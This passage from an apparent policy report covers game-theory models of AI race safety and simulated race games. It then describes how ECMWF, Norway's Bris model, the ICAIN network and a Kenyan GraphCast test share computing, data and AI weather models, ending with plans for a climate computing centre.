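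Two teams are enough to show the effect. Suppose that both know that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The trailing team can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will not try to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, that is, s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if the gap Δ is larger than e. When the teams are bitter enemies (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if the gap is 0.8 and 90 per cent if it is 0.1.

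When capabilities are hidden, each team knows only that its own capability and its rival's could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Bitter enemies then both choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Cutting safety by one more percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning from 50 to about 51 per cent, which no longer makes up for the extra danger. If both teams could see both capabilities, the average gap of 1/3 between them would give an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent.

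But this average combines opposite effects. If the teams learn that they are nearly level, less than 0.5 apart, the leader cuts safety below what it would have chosen without knowing the gap, which makes the race more dangerous. The leader can choose more safety if the gap turns out to be larger.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects how much racers invest in safety. This setup is closer to the position of real governments, which have some idea of a rival's chips and published models but may know little about its unreleased ones.

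Roussel and colleagues model uncertainty about the technology, as distinct from uncertainty about the rival. Each of two states either pauses, putting safety first, or races and accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses can still win, but with lower odds. The model expresses the loss from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

When two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. In this case, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues show that both states race if C is below about 1.6, face a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause if it is above 8.9. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of what a safe winner gets, the two boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues say that this effect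 of a smaller winner's advantage agrees with the results of Armstrong's team and Emery-Xu's team.

Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the boundaries to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations it acts more like luck. The more the outcome of the race depends on luck, the less a state gains by cutting corners.

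When one state is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while its rival races because it sees a small chance to overtake. More trust would not solve this problem, because the rival races even when it knows that the leader is holding back.

### When rivals can respond

The players in these models choose only once, but real developers can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which players can do this. The players are two profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

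At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race). Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. Safety research and public institutions improve at a steady speed g, which is slower than an all-out race. Their progress determines the safety threshold, the level of capability the world can handle at a given time.

A disaster can happen at any moment, but only when the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. During a pause, the danger continues until safety measures are adequate for the existing models.

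A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability, A₁, and falls with its rival's, A₂:

profit = exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α greater than β

Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing by both firms with a pattern they call pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level move up together at speed g and stay on the threshold. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait. A leader far above the threshold may refuse to wait, since it would lose growth by waiting and still be exposed to the danger for a long time.

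Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of a permanent race in a single number, the effective hazard λ. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
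- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed of racing over pacing. When both firms race, each gains α from its own extra progress and loses β from its rival's, so racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits. If the hazard is smaller than this, the firms do better racing together than pacing together. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up the full (1 − g)α by slowing down, so the hazard must be larger to make slowing down worthwhile.

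With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between the two, with an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then races. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. The middle range therefore resembles the trust dilemma, since each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

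The threat of a race can also keep both firms pacing. In the middle range, they can agree to pace, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. The threat is believable because once one firm races, the other's best reply is to race too.

Faster progress on safety (a higher g) encourages pacing because firms give up less by doing it. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms also have more reason to pace when the hazard is higher or when they are more patient.

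### Why transparency can help or hurt

So far, each firm is assumed to see its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new AI model stays hidden for a fixed time before release, and that it brings neither profit nor risk until then. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g) times this lag before its rival can react.

When the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the lag is. When it is high enough, pacing can survive any lag. At hazards in between, pacing is possible only if the lag is short. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is about 0.09. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. This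 transparency makes pacing possible, but firms may still race.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once. When they learn that a rival is close, they know that cutting safety is more likely to win them the race, and no rival can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms keep adjusting their pace. If each firm can see the other speed up, it can speed up too, so neither gains much by racing ahead and both are less tempted to do it.

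Which model fits better depends on how quickly a lead becomes decisive. Openness should help if a government can still catch up after discovering that its rival has cheated. But if a breakthrough could settle the race within weeks, the government may discover the cheating too late, and the older model fits better.

The kind of information also matters. A leak showing that a rival is only a month behind would encourage a sprint. Inspections that keep confirming that both sides have slowed down would discourage one, and they need not reveal exactly how capable either side's best model is.

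Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other's military secrets. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman draw on this work but are less worried about the problem for superintelligence, because they expect its data centres to be too large to hide. They admit that cheaper or more widely spread training would make control harder.

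### Forty-three simulated races

Formal models leave out confusion, domestic politics and bad faith, but role-playing games can include some of these. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The sessions show how people interested in AI imagined a race before the AI models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

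Four teams played the American government, the Chinese government and two large technology companies. Each turn represented about two years. On each turn, a team could take two policy actions it invented and divide its research effort across a fixed technology tree, and it could keep either choice secret. All teams chose before learning what the others had done. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice. The tree led to "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

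Teams in the simulation games found it hard to cooperate. Companies urged governments to prioritize safety but often neglected it themselves. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and in quite a few games the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When the facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it was complying, usually at least one was not. In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the chance to delay their final system for safety reasons, and no team took it.

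Good outcomes nearly always required coordination. Players had the best chance of reaching one when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and then agreed on treaties with strict verification. Agreements rushed at the end usually failed. The facilitators also came to believe it was critical to guarantee that the losing side could keep its independence and form of government. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, such a guarantee reduces the winner's advantage.

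A build-up of conventional military power could be less destabilising than one of cyber power, perhaps because players could see the conventional build-up but often not the cyber one. This observation also supports Fudenberg and Koh's view of secrecy.

The games are weak evidence about how often any of this would happen. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote up their own impressions. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, so Westerners usually played the Chinese leaders. The rules also shaped the results. The designers made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, though they later found the pace surprisingly accurate, and they set up the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. Players trying to win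 within a few hours had less reason to wait than a real government would.

Role-play is better at showing how a plan might fail. Treaty designers can learn from it that a runner-up in the AI race may attack, or that an election may wreck an agreement. Researchers could also use it to test the idea of a climate consortium more directly, by running the same scenario many times, giving half the groups a joint climate programme and comparing how often agreements hold in each half. The 43 sessions included no such comparison.

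### What a climate consortium could change

A climate consortium could more plausibly change p, one side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back, than any other quantity in these models. Years of regular contact might show officials that their counterparts keep promises even when they lose something by it. But the effect would be small if a state that planned to race would also gladly join. The officials who decide on frontier AI may also see no connection between a rival's honesty about rainfall data and its plans for superintelligence. The 2026 talks between the United States and China bear on p more directly because they concern AI.

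A climate or pandemic research consortium has less power over the payoffs. The benefit it could withhold from a racing member would be small compared with national survival. It would also do little to reduce the winner's advantage, something a joint frontier laboratory could do more directly.

Pandemic work is more directly connected to the safety threshold, because Fudenberg and Koh count the preparedness of institutions as part of it. A network that detects outbreaks early might help the world cope with AI that makes it easier to engineer diseases. Better preparedness favours pacing if it raises g, the speed at which developers can advance safely. But if it only makes a disaster less likely or less severe, it makes racing more attractive, because fear of disaster holds the players back.

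A consortium would probably do little to help detect cheating sooner. It could keep accurate records of who uses its own supercomputers, but a secret training run would take place elsewhere. However, its engineers might develop ways to check what a computer has been doing without reading the data on it, and inspectors could later use these methods at frontier AI sites.

Pooling could make a race worse if it spread skills that also matter at the frontier. In Armstrong's model, narrowing a known gap between two bitter enemies from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. Based on that model, Roussel and colleagues also expect that more competitors would leave less room for restraint. A weather model is unlikely to narrow the gap between the United States and China, but a pool that gave its members thousands of chips and let them train general-purpose models would carry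 more risk.

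## How European weather services share computers, data and AI software

ECMWF runs the most developed pool of shared data, software, computing power and staff in weather science. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 23 member states, 12 co-operating states with fewer rights, and 578 staff in Reading, Bonn and Bologna. ECMWF's supercomputer in Bologna can make 30 million billion calculations a second. The countries have shared resources in this way for half a century, and began long before any of them used the pool for AI.

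### Votes, bills and computer time

Nineteen European countries drafted the treaty that created the centre. Governments signed it in October 1973, and it came into force on 1 November 1975 after 13 had ratified it, according to Tiki-Toki's *ECMWF History*, an online timeline.

The current rules are in ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005), which took effect in 2010. Each member has one vote on the governing council, but a budget passes only if two-thirds of the members agree and those members pay at least two-thirds of the contributions. On the provisional scale in the treaty's annex, West Germany was to pay 21 per cent and France 20 per cent. Their combined share would have been enough to block a budget, though neither share was enough alone.

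The council sets the scale of contributions every three years, based on each country's average national income. It can temporarily reduce the contribution of a country with a low income per head. A country that joins also pays a one-off sum towards what the others have already spent. These contributions brought in £62.7 million of the centre's £189.2 million revenue in 2024, according to ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024*. Other main sources were externally funded work, including two large EU programmes, and sales of forecasts and data.

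Members get at least a quarter of the supercomputer for their own use, at no further charge. Under ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025), up to a tenth of this share goes to research projects, which the centre ranks by their relevance to its own objectives. Members split 35 per cent of the remainder equally and the other 65 per cent in proportion to what they pay.

Suppose the members' share is 100 units of computer time and research projects take 10. Each of the 23 members then gets about 1.4 units from the part divided equally. A country that pays 20 per cent of the contributions gets another 11.7 units, and a country that pays 0.2 per cent gets another 0.1. The large country pays 100 times as much as the small one and receives about nine times as much computer time.

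### Free data, open software and reserved chips

The EU pays for ERA5 through Copernicus, its Earth observation programme. ECMWF runs the Copernicus climate service for the EU under an agreement that lasts until the end of 2028. In 2025 it moved the Copernicus datasets to the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the data if they credit the source. The countries that fund ERA5 through the EU are not all ECMWF members. Poland, for example, belongs to the EU but appears on neither list in ECMWF's *Member States*.

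ECMWF was slower to give away its own forecasts. The convention grants it exclusive worldwide ownership of everything it produces, and it has long sold forecasts to outside customers. Since October 2025 it has offered all its data under the same open licence as ERA5, though it can still charge for delivery.

ECMWF's AI model, the AIFS, has been part of its daily forecast service since February 2025, and a version that produces many alternative forecasts followed that July. ECMWF reports that their medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than those of its physics model. The physics model still gives finer detail, with a grid spacing of 9 kilometres compared with 31 for the AI models. Anyone can download the trained AI models and run them.

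Anemoi is the software with which ECMWF built the AIFS. Dramsch, Raoult and colleagues, in *Introducing Anemoi*, announced it in 2024 on behalf of ECMWF and a range of national weather services. It covers three jobs:

- It rearranges weather archives into the order in which a training program reads them, and calculates the averages that put temperature, wind and pressure on a common scale.
- It spreads training over many GPUs and records each experiment so that other teams can repeat it.
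- It runs the finished model to make forecasts.

ECMWF and its partners have used the program to prepare more than 150 training datasets, according to ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*. The sources include ERA5, ECMWF's daily forecasting data, satellite and ground observations, and the archives of national services. Outsiders can use the program and the version of ERA5 prepared for training, but not everything the members have made with them, because only permitted users can access the catalogue where teams exchange datasets, models and experiments.

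Access to GPUs is more restricted: apart from some research projects, only approved users from the national weather services of member and co-operating states can use them. In 2025 ECMWF opened a new cluster of 120 GPUs in Bologna, and its cloud service has 32 older ones. ECMWF bought GPUs for machine learning in 2024, and its council reserved half of them for the centre, a quarter for members' own work and a quarter for their joint Machine Learning Project. If that split covers the whole new cluster, the joint project has 30 GPUs for 17 national services.

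### How Norway built its own model

Norway's mountains and fjords make a 31-kilometre grid too coarse for local forecasts. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) had analyses of the Nordic region at 2.5 kilometres, each a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. But the usable record began only in February 2020, when the system that produced the analyses changed substantially.

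Nipen, Haugen and colleagues (2024) report in *Regional data-driven weather modeling with a global stretched-grid* that models trained on only two or three years of data predicted large weather systems poorly. They therefore trained their model, Bris, on 43 years of ERA5 data before adding Nordic data. Bris covers the whole globe with a coarse grid that narrows to 2.5 kilometres over the Nordic countries, so a single model can simulate a storm as it crosses the Atlantic and reaches Norway. In the later training, they gave errors in the Nordic region a third of the total weight, although the region covers 1.2 per cent of the Earth's surface. Training took about 6,300 GPU-hours in total on Norway's national computing facilities.

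The next version produces a range of possible forecasts instead of one. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, trained it in three stages:

| Stage | Global data (31 km) | Nordic data (2.5 km) | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ERA5 | None | 1979–2021 |
| 2 | ECMWF's daily analyses | None | 2016–2021 |
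| 3 | ECMWF's daily analyses | Nordic analyses | 2020–2025 |

They also took over a scoring method from the AIFS. Training generates several forecasts at once and scores them together. For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ of a quantity whose true value is y, the score, leaving out a small correction, is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

and lower is better. The first part penalises errors, and the second rewards forecasts for differing from each other. If the true wind speed is 5 metres per second, two forecasts of 4 score 1, while forecasts of 4 and 6 score 0. At high resolution, this method alone produced noisy rain maps. The Norwegian team added a second score that compares patterns at different spatial scales, and then published the trained model and its settings for others to use.

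MET Norway has run this version four times a day since October 2025, for internal purposes. Against measurements from 254 Norwegian weather stations, it beat the Nordic physics-based system by an average of 13 per cent on temperature and 10 per cent on air pressure. The two were nearly level on wind and rain. During Storm Dave in April 2026, the model located the strong winds correctly but underestimated their peaks. Its forecasts are also generally too similar to one another, so they understate the uncertainty. A three-day forecast takes half a minute on one GPU and uses about 5 watt-hours of electricity, compared with 2,300 for the physics-based system.

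Norway relies on the wider European pool most for training. Nordhagen and colleagues used up to 256 GPUs at a time on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, with computing time from the EU. *Enhancing a high resolution data-driven weather prediction model with surface descriptors* (2026) puts a complete retraining of Bris at 24,000 GPU-hours, which is about four days on 256 GPUs or a month of uninterrupted use of all 32 GPUs in ECMWF's cloud. The data and software were already free, but limited computing time made it impractical to retrain the model for each new set of inputs, such as descriptions of the land surface. The researchers instead left Bris unchanged and trained an extra output stage, which took about 2,500 GPU-hours.

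Norway also needs the pool every day, because each Bris forecast starts from ECMWF's latest global analysis as well as the Nordic one. ECMWF's *Anemoi* (2026) reports that Germany's weather service similarly built an AI model, AICON, with Anemoi and now runs it operationally.

### Seventeen services and no central laboratory

Norway and Switzerland lead the Machine Learning Project, through which national services develop such models together. ECMWF's council approved it in December 2023, and work began in June 2024. The council had already set aside £8.365 million from a budget surplus for four years of AI work, including this project. Spread evenly, that is about £2.1 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of ECMWF's revenue in 2024.

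Katrin Ehlert of MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, describes five work packages in *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* (2026). Three are scientific: building forecasting models, producing sets of alternative forecasts, and estimating current weather from observations. The other two cover computer systems for daily use and staff training. With no central laboratory, researchers stay at their own institutions, follow a common work plan, visit one another and share time on ECMWF's GPUs. ECMWF also helps fund the participating services' work.

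The arrangement lets countries divide up questions that each would otherwise have to answer alone. For example, researchers from Belgium and the Netherlands compared the Norwegian type of model with one that covers only a region and takes conditions at its edges from a global model. The two were about equally accurate. The regional type benefited from good information at its edges, while the Norwegian type was easier to scale up and could run on its own.

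The project's total of 17 services includes Slovenia's, which joins in January 2027. Morocco and Latvia joined with effect from January 2026, although the directors signed the agreement only on 19 June, as Meteorological Technology International reported. Both are co-operating states, so the project expanded among countries that already had ties to ECMWF. An earlier ECMWF project page, *The MLPP in a nutshell*, invited only member states to become partners. Morocco is the only African country taking part. Joining gives its weather service funding and a place in the joint research, but Morocco already received ECMWF's forecasts and had some access to its computers.

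Even with the same software, members do not all have the same ability to build a model. Ehlert describes several difficulties. Some services have established systems for training and checking models, while others still do much of this work by hand. An experiment may give different results on another computer unless the teams match their software versions, data and settings. Large models need a lot of compute and are not always easy to run at existing supercomputing centres. Good regional data take time to prepare. The services have responded by building high-resolution regional datasets together and sharing partly trained models, so that each can concentrate its spending on the last, local stage.

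### Connecting separate supercomputers

Most of the data are in Bologna, but many of the chips are elsewhere. ECMWF's main archive holds about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Copying it over a dedicated line at 100 gigabits a second would take two and a half years.

A Swiss pilot project tries to reduce data copying. Geenen, Benallegue and colleagues (2025), in *ECMWF contributes to Swiss supercomputing project in weather and climate science*, describe a storage system in Bologna called the DataHypercube. It sits beside the archive, extracts only the data that a training run needs, and sends them over two 100-gigabit lines to Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano that is one of Europe's fastest for AI. The Swiss supercomputing centre can access the storage machines as if they were in its own building. Switzerland can therefore train models on its own chips without keeping a second archive,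 and ECMWF hopes to use the same method with other members.

The Italian, Swiss and European research networks had to manage the link jointly. Sabrina Tomassini of the Italian network said this took "a high level of collaboration and trust among operators". Engineers seem to build trust through shared infrastructure, though here they worked for organisations whose governments were already on good terms.

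The EU supplies much larger machines through EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme. Anemoi runs on five of them, including Leonardo and Finland's LUMI. Researchers apply for time through calls, which offer different forms of access for testing software, developing AI applications and running large scientific projects. Weather services therefore share these machines with people who build other kinds of AI. EuroHPC is closer to general AI development than ECMWF's own computers are, because its machines serve more than one science.

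Destination Earth, an EU programme that began in December 2021, uses the same machines to build "digital twins" of the planet. These are detailed simulations in which users can change the conditions, for example to see how a past flood might have unfolded in a warmer climate. ECMWF works with more than 100 institutions to build two of them, one for extreme weather and one for adapting to climate change. The EU later gave the programme substantial extra money for AI. The programme's researchers now have prototype AI models of the ocean, waves, sea ice, land and rivers, which they want to join into a model of the whole Earth system.

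### What keeps the members in

Weather services need forecasts every day, so ECMWF's members benefit long before any research project produces results. Few could afford the same computers alone. But ECMWF's open-data policy has weakened one reason to pay for membership, since a country can now use the forecasts without joining. Members still have votes, a share of the supercomputer and a say in what the centre develops.

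The treaty also makes leaving slow and expensive. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the second financial year after the year in which the country gives notice, so a government that gave notice in March 2027 would remain a member until the end of 2029. It would still owe its share of commitments made before then and would lose its claim on the centre's assets.

A large member's departure could even close the centre. Unless the remaining members vote otherwise, ECMWF dissolves if withdrawals raise their contributions by a fifth. When a country that pays a share d leaves, the others' bills rise by d/(1 − d), so the limit is

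d/(1 − d) = 1/5, that is, d = 1/6

On the treaty's original scale, the departure of West Germany or France would have crossed the threshold, but Britain's, at 16.66 per cent, would have fallen just short.

Other rules stop any one government from controlling the centre. No country can reserve a job for its own citizens, and staff may not take instructions from any government. The centre is also immune from the jurisdiction of its members' courts.

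These rules have lasted through some political upheaval. Yugoslavia helped draft the treaty. The council ended its membership in 2001, after the country had broken up, and Slovenia, Croatia and Serbia are now members. Britain left the EU in 2020 but stayed in ECMWF, which is not an EU body, and the headquarters are still in Reading. In December 2020 the members chose Bonn for a third site, which now concentrates on EU projects.

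ECMWF's EU funding is less secure than its treaty, because the agreements for Copernicus and Destination Earth run for fixed periods. Members' contributions cover only about a third of its revenue. If the EU did not renew the agreements, ECMWF could keep making forecasts, but its members would have to find another way to pay for work such as ERA5's successor.

### Who is outside, and what the pool is for

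The United States, China, Russia, India and Japan are neither members nor co-operating states. The treaty allows any country to apply, but every existing member has to agree. Contributions depend on national income, so the United States or China would immediately become the largest contributor and could probably block budgets on its own. European governments would be giving a newcomer a great deal of influence.

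American and Chinese institutions still have contact with ECMWF. The centre uses satellite data from the American weather agency NOAA, and every day it runs AI weather models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Huawei to compare them with the AIFS. This contact is useful to meteorologists, but it does not commit the American or Chinese government to anything, and ECMWF can run a published model without working with the company that made it.

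The Serbian law ratifying the convention, Otvoreni parlament's *Zakon o potvrđivanju Originalne konvencije 1975 o osnivanju Evropskog centra* (2014), includes the founders' preamble, which begins with the European economy. The preamble then mentions the development of meteorology in Europe, public safety and the need for "resources on a scale exceeding those normally practicable at national level". The amended version lists much the same reasons and adds an expected benefit to Europe's data-processing industry. Neither text gives better relations between rival powers as a purpose, and easing rivalry over AI could hardly have been a motive in 1973.

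The leaders of the AI work have been more openly competitive. According to ECMWF's *European met services pool resources to intensify use of AI*, when the council approved the Machine Learning Project, the heads of the Norwegian and Swiss weather services said in a joint statement that collaboration would be "key to Europe's leadership in weather prediction". In September 2026 Martin Palkovič, ECMWF's director of computing, said that its supercomputer "enables Europe to compete collectively" (ECMWF, 2026). The same article lists "strategic independence" among the benefits of ECMWF running its own machines. These people describe the pool as a way for Europe to keep up with competitors, although none of them were talking about frontier AI, and wanting to forecast storms better than others is harmless.

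The founders' silence does not settle the matter, because a pool can have effects that its founders never planned. Greece and Turkey offer a rough test. Both helped draft ECMWF's treaty, and both are members today. Sharing a forecasting centre for decades has not ended their military rivalry over Cyprus and the Aegean, though nobody can tell whether the rivalry would have been worse otherwise.

ECMWF could not easily have used membership to enforce a bargain over AI, either. Such a bargain would need a threat like expulsion, but the council can expel a country only for breaking the convention, and only by a unanimous vote of the others. The convention's obligations concern matters such as contributions and the independence of staff, so a member could build any frontier model and remain in good standing.

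## Networks that lend computing power, and plans for a world climate centre

A forecaster in Kenya can download ERA5 for free but has little chance of using ECMWF's GPUs, which the centre keeps mainly for its members. The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) tries to match researchers in this position with supercomputing centres willing to lend machines. Other scientists want governments to build new machines for climate modelling, and some groups cooperate without sharing machines.

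### Borrowed supercomputers

Seven organisations, none of them American or Chinese, launched ICAIN at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. The founders were ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL, the Swiss foreign ministry, the Swiss and Finnish national supercomputing centres, the European AI research network ELLIS, and Data Science Africa, a non-profit that trains African researchers (ETH Zurich, 2024). The Swiss centre, CSCS, offered time on the Alps supercomputer, and the Finnish centre offered time on LUMI.

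Researchers apply with a project and receive only the resources they cannot get elsewhere. In return, they must publish their results and be open about their models and training data. Data Science Africa joined to give its members new opportunities and to share their expertise with the rest of the network.

The founders launched ICAIN before deciding who would choose the projects. ETH Zurich's announcement gave no budget, and the financing was still to be secured during 2024. The Swiss foreign ministry's (FDFA) *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024) also left the selection criteria and governance for later that year. According to Swissinfo's *How a Swiss-led global network fosters greater access to AI*, the ministry then planned an independent legal entity to match projects with computers, so that no government could be suspected of interfering.

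*ICAIN*, from the Finnish centre CSC, gave early 2025 as the target for full operation. The network seems to have missed that target by at least several months, since a July 2025 photo caption in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls Katharina Frey its "future" executive director. She had the job by February 2026.

Funding was still a problem for ICAIN in July 2025. Mary-Anne Hartley, who leads its health and humanitarian work, told a meeting that the partners donated their computing and that many people worked out of goodwill. She asked for common funding tied to measurable results (transcript in Digital Watch, *Democratizing AI*, 2025). Donations are quick to arrange, but a supercomputing centre can stop them under pressure from its own users.

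Russo (2026), writing for CSCS, lists five pilot projects:

- weather forecasts for African farmers, led by Ciira wa Maina of Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya
- language models for humanitarian work, with the International Committee of the Red Cross
- early detection of plant diseases, using AI and measurements of reflected light
- training in AI for farming communities in East Africa
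- an educational game called "The AI Driving License"

ETH Zurich's announcement lists pandemics among the problems that AI could help with, but none of the five pilots deals with epidemics. Swissinfo reports that in the Red Cross project, the organisation keeps complete control of its sensitive data, because people in war zones will stop talking to it if they can't trust it to keep what they say confidential. An epidemic project would need the same control over its data.

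ICAIN was still active in July 2026, when EPFL (2026) announced a study that the network had arranged with the United Nations' computing centre. The researchers tested how safely Apertus, an open Swiss language model, behaved in an institutional setting, including whether it resisted harmful requests and recognised questions it should not answer. The study is useful to public bodies, but it connected a leading European laboratory with a UN agency, whereas ICAIN's founders had set out to help isolated researchers.

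### The Kenyan test of GraphCast

Maina's team wanted to know how well GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, works in Africa. GraphCast has about 36.7 million parameters, and its developers trained it on ERA5 for 1979–2017, according to *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026). Training minimises an error that, without its weights for altitude and for different variables, is

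average over grid cells of aᵢ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

where x̂ᵢ is the forecast for a cell, xᵢ is the ERA5 value, and aᵢ adjusts for the cell's area. Two things follow for Africa. A square kilometre of empty ocean counts as much as one of farmland. And because the target is ERA5 and not a rain gauge, GraphCast learns to reproduce whatever ERA5 gets wrong. If the reanalysis misses local storms in the Kenyan highlands, a model with a perfect training score will miss them too.

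The team built a data pipeline, ran GraphCast on Alps, and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 weather stations across the continent. Russo reports that errors in rainfall and temperature were about twice those typical for European regions.

Maina blames the training data, which do not always capture local African weather. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate this cause from others. Much tropical rain falls in short, local thunderstorms, which are hard for any model to predict, and a gauge at one spot may stay dry while heavy rain falls on the rest of its grid cell. The European figure is also a typical value, not the result of running the same test on European stations. The direction of the result is easier to trust than its size, since *Towards Affordable Weather Forecasting in South Africa* found that another AI model, Aurora, also did worse over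 South Africa than over Europe and the United States.

Maina proposes fine-tuning as a remedy, which means training the finished model further on regional data. The Norwegian developers of Bris did much the same, but they had detailed analyses of the whole Nordic region to train on. Ligawa and Kaburia, in *Weather Monitoring*, describe a much sparser record in Africa, where the TAHMO initiative has installed nearly 800 stations. If these were evenly spaced, each would cover about 38,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Switzerland, but they are unevenly spaced and leave large gaps.

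The Kenyan researchers had never used a machine as large as Alps, and CSCS engineers helped them learn how. They also have the pipeline, which combines ERA5 with station measurements, and hope to use it in an app that gives farmers local forecasts. But GraphCast belongs to Google, and the team would again need time on a supercomputer like Alps, which is in Lugano, to retrain the model.

Completely retraining Norway's Bris model on a single GPU would take 2.7 years, and even the less demanding method of training only an extra output stage would take more than three months. The South African study tests another method that needs less computing, which adjusts only a small part of the model. Running forecasts takes far less computing than training, so the team could probably have done a smaller version of its test without Alps. Maina told Swissinfo that the extra power allows research "on a larger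 scale".

The pilot therefore strengthened Kenya's ability to test AI weather models more than its ability to build them. Testing matters because a weather service that trusted GraphCast's European record could mislead farmers about when to plant. But better forecasts may depend as much on new weather stations as on chips. ITWeb reports that Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is funding another project, Forecast4Africa, to develop open forecasting tools and fill gaps in the data. It will start in South Africa, where it plans to install automatic weather stations.

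### Equality, sovereignty and rivalry

ICAIN's founders mainly wanted to reduce inequality between countries. By 2026 the Swiss government was also describing the network in terms of national independence. The FDFA's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) calls it an initiative for "trusted, sovereign and fit-for-purpose AI", which would let governments build and run AI systems on their own terms. Hartley told the July 2025 meeting that "sovereign AI" can sound selfish. She used the term to mean that people should be able to take a shared model and make it their own.

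At the same meeting, Bernard Maissen, a Swiss state secretary, warned that a growing perception of an AI race among leading nations could deepen global polarisation. He proposed political dialogue in response, including the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. He described ICAIN as a way to give more people a voice in AI research. Hartley said that bringing people together reduces destructive competition, but she was talking about researchers and their "individual egos".

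ICAIN is more likely to affect where people build AI, because a network that lends time for training language models spreads more general skills than one that lends time only for weather forecasts. Alps is a general-purpose machine, and Swiss researchers depended on it to develop the language model Apertus. They planned a version with 70 billion parameters, roughly 1,900 times as many as GraphCast. AI Singapore, a national research programme, is working with them to adapt such models to Southeast Asian languages.

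### A CERN for climate

Climate modellers want far larger machines because of the thunderstorms that coarse models cannot represent. Conventional climate models often divide the atmosphere into cells about 100 kilometres wide and use approximate formulas for the storms inside them. With cells about a kilometre wide, a model could simulate large storms directly. But halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and also forces the model to take time steps half as long, so that

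computing needed ∝ 1/(cell width)³

Reducing a model's grid spacing from 100 kilometres to 1 kilometre multiplies the computation by a million, even without adding vertical layers. Going from 9 kilometres, the spacing of ECMWF's physics model, to 1 kilometre multiplies it by 729.

In 2008, scientists at a modelling summit in Reading called for multinational computing facilities devoted to climate. Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist, gave the idea its usual name in his 2011 *Physics World* article "A CERN for climate change". His argument resembled the one for the original CERN.

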